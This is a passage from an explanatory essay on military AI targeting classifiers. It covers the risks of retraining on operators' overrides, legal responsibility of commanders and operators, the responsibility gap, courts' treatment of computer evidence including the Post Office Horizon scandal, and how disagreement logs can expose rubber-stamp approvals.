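In the example of 10,000 assessments, this would teach the model at least 390 wrong answers. In an estimated 60 of the 300 overrides, the system was right and the operator was wrong. In 30 of the 100 cases where the command followed the system, the system's mistake would be labelled correct. The remaining 300 wrong answers are the shared errors, which everyone had accepted.

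Even so, 390 errors is fewer than the 570 the system makes now, so the retrained model might be more accurate on average. But operators' mistakes are rarely random. Suppose most of the 60 wrong overrides involved small boats at night, which the current system flagged and operators habitually dismissed as fishermen. The retrained model would learn to dismiss those boats too, removing the only remaining warning about them. Disagreements would also become rarer, and a manager could easily mistake that for an improvement.

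Training the model on choices that operators made after seeing its rating creates another feedback loop. If the rating pulled an operator's answer towards it, the model is partly learning from its own output.

Training only on confirmed outcomes avoids copying anyone's opinion, but it brings back the problem of selective checking. The confirmed disagreements include only 30 of the 300 overrides but 90 of the 100 other disagreements. To correct for this, each checked override should count ten times in training, and each checked case from the other group about 1.1 times. Each sampled agreement should count 50 times. These weights are valid only if cases were checked at random, as assumed before, and with only 30 checked overrides, one wrongly identified boat would count as ten.

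Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from learning whether it was correct. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) concerns models that predict whether patients will recover brain function after a cardiac arrest. If doctors expect no recovery and withdraw life support, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the doctors were right. A model trained to treat such deaths as confirmed predictions would learn to repeat the doctors' pessimism even where it was mistaken. Likewise, a boat that nobody inspected should stay labelled "unknown" rather than become a "fishing boat" because no one proved otherwise.

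The command should also keep a set of confirmed cases that it never uses for training, including some in which the old system was right and the operator was wrong. Before a new version goes into service, it can run on live contacts for a few weeks with its output hidden from operators. If it now agrees with the operators about small boats at night, the reviewers should send a drone to look at some of those boats before counting the agreement as an improvement.

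## Using the record to hold people responsible

The records that help a command fix its classifier can also be used to end someone's career or send them to prison. Suppose contact A had appeared during a war and, instead of sending the drone, the commander had ordered the intercept crew to open fire, killing two fishermen. A prosecutor would want to know what the commander knew, how much time and what alternatives the commander had, and who had the authority to decide.

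### What the record proves about one person

| To be proved | What the record would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The operator told the commander about the nets at 05:42:20, on saved audio | Whether the commander took it in |
| Time | 45 seconds from the warning to the order; about 18 minutes until the boat could reach the harbour | How much else the commander was dealing with, unless the log of other contacts shows it |
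| Alternatives | A drone was ready and needed about 9 minutes | Whether the commander was keeping it for something else |
| Authority | The watch commander could order the crew to fire | Whether a superior had pressed for it by telephone |

The drone could have identified the boat and still left the crew time to reach it, so the commander could not plausibly claim there was no time to look. The same record would help a commander whose operator had kept quiet, because it would show that nobody had passed on a doubt.

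Courts judge commanders on what they could know at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops had devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark because he expected a Russian advance that never came. The judges acquitted him on that charge because the destruction had seemed necessary given what he knew. A good disagreement record preserves the information a commander had when making the decision.

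Proof that the commander heard the doubt would not by itself prove a war crime. According to *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025), war crimes in the conduct of hostilities require direct intent, so a commander who sincerely believed the boat was an attack craft would probably escape conviction.

In September 2009, in a case that did not involve AI, a German colonel named Georg Klein ordered two American aircraft to bomb fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan, that the Taliban had stolen. The pilots suggested flying low first to scatter the people around the tankers, and Klein refused. The bombs killed dozens of people, many of them civilians. German prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because Klein, relying on an informant, was convinced that only insurgents were present. The prosecutors knew about the pilots' suggestion, but it could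 not prove that Klein intended to kill civilians.

The same evidence would count for more under a lower standard. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, and a commander who dismisses a specific warning with 18 minutes to spare looks reckless. Bo expects AI to push the law towards this lower standard, with responsibility depending on which risks a person could foresee. A command can also discipline an officer for skipping a feasible precaution without proving a crime.

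Command responsibility, a separate doctrine, makes superiors answerable for crimes their subordinates commit. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, superiors are responsible if they knew of a breach, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that one was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures to stop it. The doctrine does not make a commander liable for a classifier's errors, because a classifier is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. But if a watch officer repeatedly ordered crews to fire on boats that operators had identified as fishing boats, the disagreement records would be the kind of information Article 86 describes, and an admiral who received them would have to act to stop the attacks.

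Officers may not know which standard will apply to them. An article on The Cove argues that published Australian doctrine has not yet defined the standard for a commander who has 90 seconds to act on a recommendation from an ally's AI. It suggests that the operator read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and the origin of the data, and that the commander acknowledge each before authorising a strike. A legal officer would then ask five questions, the last of which is what the commander would ask if there were ten more seconds. A recorded answer to that question would be unusually good evidence of the commander's doubts.

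### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally blame people only for what they could foresee and control. The makers of a learning system can't fully predict its behaviour and its users can't fully control it, so when it causes harm, it may not be fair to blame anyone. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007.

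The gap can remain even when AI only advises and a person approves every action, because that person may have had good grounds to trust the advice. In the wartime version of contact A with no warning about the nets, the operator trusted a tested classifier, the commander trusted the operator, and the engineers never expected anyone to give the classifier an image almost two minutes old.

Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar, replies that war already has this gap. A soldier commits no crime by firing a normally reliable missile that malfunctions, or by destroying a civilian vehicle he honestly believes is a tank. Heller argues that AI makes matters worse only if it widens the gap, and he expects more accurate machines to narrow it.

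Bo accepts that the gap is old but denies that it is inevitable. She thinks armies use the word "mistake" too readily, and quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how everyone involved in a strike can blame someone else. The targeting staff believe the commander forced an estimate on them, and the commander believes the intelligence was good. She also thinks it makes little sense to compare human errors with machine errors when each produces the other.

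The better reply to Matthias is to look at the duties people had before the event. Somebody approved the classifier without testing it on old images. Somebody decided the screen didn't need to show an image's age, and somebody set the cut-off at 0.60. None of them could have foreseen the deaths of these two fishermen, but each had a duty to guard against a type of error.

Disagreement records strengthen this reply because they make errors foreseeable. If 14 earlier records had shown that old images misled the classifier, and the head of surveillance had received a summary of those records, the fifteenth case would not be a surprise, and investigators could ask why the camera feed was still slow.

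Records can also help establish causation. Bo warns that a causation test may be impossible when the AI's workings are opaque. In the invented example, however, replaying contact A gave good evidence that the slow feed caused the recommendation, even though nobody can explain the network's calculation.

Better records close only part of the responsibility gap. When harm results from small, forgivable errors by six people, records can document each error, but criminal law offers no remedy. Victims can still be compensated without proof of a crime. Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces, and the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for serious harm to civilians even when nobody broke the law.

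As of 2025, Bo knew of no war crimes prosecution involving AI targeting. States also have wide discretion over their own inquiries. Just Security's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult* notes that the law of armed conflict does not specify what evidence investigators must collect, and that critics accuse states of too often calling incidents accidents when the cause was systemic. A count of similar disagreements in the logs would make a finding of accident harder to defend.

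### The record as evidence

A court will first ask whether the record is genuine. In American federal courts, a party can authenticate a computer record under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the system and showing that it produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this wording confuses authenticity with reliability. For contact A, hashes can show that the record is authentic, meaning that the classifier did produce "attack craft, 0.70" that morning, but the classification was wrong because the boat was a fishing boat.

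What a party has to prove also depends on how it uses the entry. The classifier's accuracy hardly matters if a prosecutor uses the 0.70 to show what was on the commander's screen, but it is the central issue if the defence uses the number to show that the boat was hostile. The operator's remark about the nets is a person's statement, so the hearsay rules apply to it. Unlike the classifier, the operator can be called to explain the remark and be cross-examined.

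Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, an expert's opinion must rest on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party might avoid these tests by presenting an AI system's output through a witness who only operated the system. Proposed Rule 707 addresses this problem. The original draft, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would have applied the same tests to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except for the output of basic scientific instruments.

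The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft rule, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Public comment was mixed. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. Civil liberties groups told the committee that prosecutors were already using AI evidence without experts. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage this practice. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that the status quo already allows it, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

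In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to recommend proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for now. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised draft that covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated. The draft requires notice to the other side and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A court could accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances. The committee planned a small conference for the autumn. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version is more than three years from taking effect.

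Even so, a command would be wise to keep records that could pass the test. For contact A, an expert would need the classifier's error rate on images as old as the one it used.

### When courts believed the computer

From 1999 the British Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded it from the subpostmasters who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them. Many subpostmasters said the computer was wrong. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from the system, according to the Law Gazette.

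English law once required proof that a computer was working properly before a court could admit its output. In 1995 the Post Office told the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, that this rule was "somewhat onerous", as Computer Weekly revealed. The commission recommended repealing the rule, and Parliament did so with effect from 2000. Since then courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

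A subpostmaster could rebut the presumption only with evidence of a fault, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held. Fujitsu kept detailed transaction records, but in many cases the Post Office neither obtained them nor disclosed them to the defence. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* explains that the Post Office also failed to disclose bugs it knew about. In 2019 a High Court judge found that the early version of Horizon had not been remotely robust, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute.

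It is debatable how much the presumption contributed to this. The Justice Gap, a legal magazine, argues that a court can admit evidence without accepting it as accurate, and asks why defence lawyers did not challenge the evidence. The Ministry of Justice blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and points out in *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* that no change to the presumption can stop a party from misleading a court. Both points are reasonable, but a rule requiring the Post Office to prove Horizon's reliability would have forced it to look at the bugs.

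Reform has been slow. The ministry called for evidence in January 2025. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project, urged it to move the burden of proof to the party relying on the software. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption, then withdrew it. The debate, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), suggests that the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, cited the minister's letter describing stricter requirements in France, Germany and India, and said that criminal courts in those countries still functioned.

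The committee that writes those rules approved a draft on 1 May for ministers to discuss with the peers involved. Its minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), record members' concern about "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer worked. The draft was meant to promote compliance with existing law on hearsay and computer evidence, a narrower aim than abolishing the presumption. The June minutes do not mention the draft, and the presumption appears to remain in force.

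An operator who overrides a classifier is in a weaker position than a subpostmaster in one respect. The subpostmaster's missing money could in principle be traced, but if contact A had left the area, the only evidence of what it was might be the classifier's figure of 0.70 and the operator's word. The operator should therefore have a right to the system's inputs, its known faults and a replay, and no tribunal should presume that the system was correct.

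### Honesty and blame

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed the same way on that approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no way to pass the warning to other airlines.

The United States set up a confidential reporting system for aviation in 1976. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the regulator, which could suspend their licences. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty if the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

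Aviation protects cockpit recordings for similar reasons. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets international rules for accident investigation, makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for other purposes. An authority may release them if it decides the benefit outweighs the likely harm to current and future investigations. In the United States, investigators publish relevant parts of the transcript but not the sound, and a judge can give the parties to a lawsuit access to more if a fair trial requires it.

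Candour matters in command posts as it does in aviation. An operator who expects a prosecutor to read every entry will write less and leave near misses unreported. But the comparison is limited, because pilots usually share the danger with their passengers, and the investigators are independent of the airline. In a command post, the people at risk may be foreigners whom the operator never sees, and the armed forces often investigate themselves. A broad legal privilege for these records could be used to hide war crimes, which states have a duty to investigate.

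The US Air Force already has a compromise for aircraft accidents. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a separate board collects its own evidence for a public report. When a company used the Freedom of Information Act to request confidential statements made to safety investigators, the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that the Air Force could withhold them.

A command could protect later interviews in this way but leave the original record open to prosecutors. Criminal investigators should always have access to the inputs, the times, the ratings and the order. The operator's doubt should be usable as evidence of what the commander was told, and by the operator in their own defence, but the command should not be able to punish the operator merely because the doubt turned out to be wrong. This protection would not cover deliberate lies or reckless conduct. A commander facing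 trial would also need access to any protected interview that might clear them, so a judge, not the command, should decide when to lift an interview's protection.

### Who can see the record

Secrecy can protect an organisation's reputation as well as its sources. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment. The widows of three civilians killed in the crash sued and asked for the accident report. The government refused, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and, according to the families, contained no real secrets. A court that later declined to reopen the case thought some details might have been sensitive at the time.

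Suppliers also have trade secrets to protect. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court allowed a judge to consider a risk score in sentencing even though the software's maker would not disclose how it weighed the factors. Reviewers rarely need a copy of the code, so a command can avoid this problem with a contract clause that lets them run the model and binds them to confidentiality.

Operators have a legitimate claim to privacy, since a full record may include their voices, their hesitations and every mistake of a twelve-hour watch. Published findings can identify operators by role instead of name, while the inspector keeps the list that links the two. Victims' families and outside investigators usually have the least access to the record and the most reason to distrust the command, and they often can't find out which unit to ask.

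| Remedy | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared inspector | Somebody outside the unit reads everything and can question witnesses | The public has to trust the inspector, whom the government may be able to dismiss |
| Sealed deposit | A court or archive holds an encrypted copy that the command cannot alter or lose | Nobody learns anything until someone orders it opened |
| Cleared lawyer for the family | Somebody on the family's side can challenge secret evidence | The lawyer usually cannot discuss that evidence with the family |
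| Published summary | Everyone learns the main findings | Readers cannot check what the command left out |

Inspectors general can be dismissed. President Trump removed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others. Confidential evidence can also disrupt a trial. In 2008 the International Criminal Court halted its first case, against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, because prosecutors had promised the United Nations and others confidentiality for documents that might have helped the defence. The trial began only after the judges had seen the material.

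These remedies work best together. The command would make a sealed deposit within days of a death, and an inspector, rather than the command, would read it and write the summary. Even a short summary could state whether AI contributed to the decision, whether anyone had objected, what kind of error occurred and how the family can claim compensation. None of that reveals how a sensor works. Al-Rawi's family has not had an answer about whether AI contributed.

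### A perfect log of a rubber stamp

A detailed log may make all this worse. Each approval carries a name, a time and a tick beside "reviewed", so a long run of hurried clicks looks like a series of human decisions. When one of those approvals gets the wrong person killed, the log makes it easy to blame whoever clicked last.

Bo cites research on aviation by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who found that control of aircraft moved to automated systems while responsibility stayed with the pilots. Elish calls someone in the pilots' position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Bo also expects criminal law to focus more on failures of supervision. An operator could then face prosecution for not stopping an error that the system gave them no realistic chance to notice.

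The Israeli intelligence source who described himself as a rubber stamp for Lavender reportedly checked little more than whether the target was male. The Israeli military rejects that account of its procedures and calls the published figures baseless. The Cove observes that either the procedures were inadequate or the documentation could not withstand independent review. Better documentation would fix only the second problem.

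One reply is that a good log exposes rubber-stamping. Suppose an officer approves 400 targets in an eight-hour shift:

$$\frac{8 \times 3{,}600}{400} = 72 \text{ seconds each}$$

If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, the officer could have read at most 48 in eight hours, so at least 352 of the 400 approvals were not real reviews. The log then supports the officer's defence and is evidence against whoever set the pace. Nobody can fairly blame a person for failing to do 67 hours' work in eight.

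That defence depends on the command logging who set the quota, who chose the number of staff, and who accepted the classifier's known error rate, as well as who clicked to approve. Exercises with planted errors would show whether officers catch mistakes before approving. If they catch only 3 of 20, their approvals are poor evidence of control, and the senior officer who received that result can no longer claim to have relied on them.

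A command can still game these measures. If the software disables the approve button for two minutes, the log will show two minutes of apparent deliberation even if the officer was only waiting for the button. The Cove warns of a similar problem with its own procedures, since an officer can follow every step and still be influenced by the recommendation. The people who set the quotas usually decide what the software logs, so they are unlikely to add their own names unless a law, a court or an outside inspector makes them.
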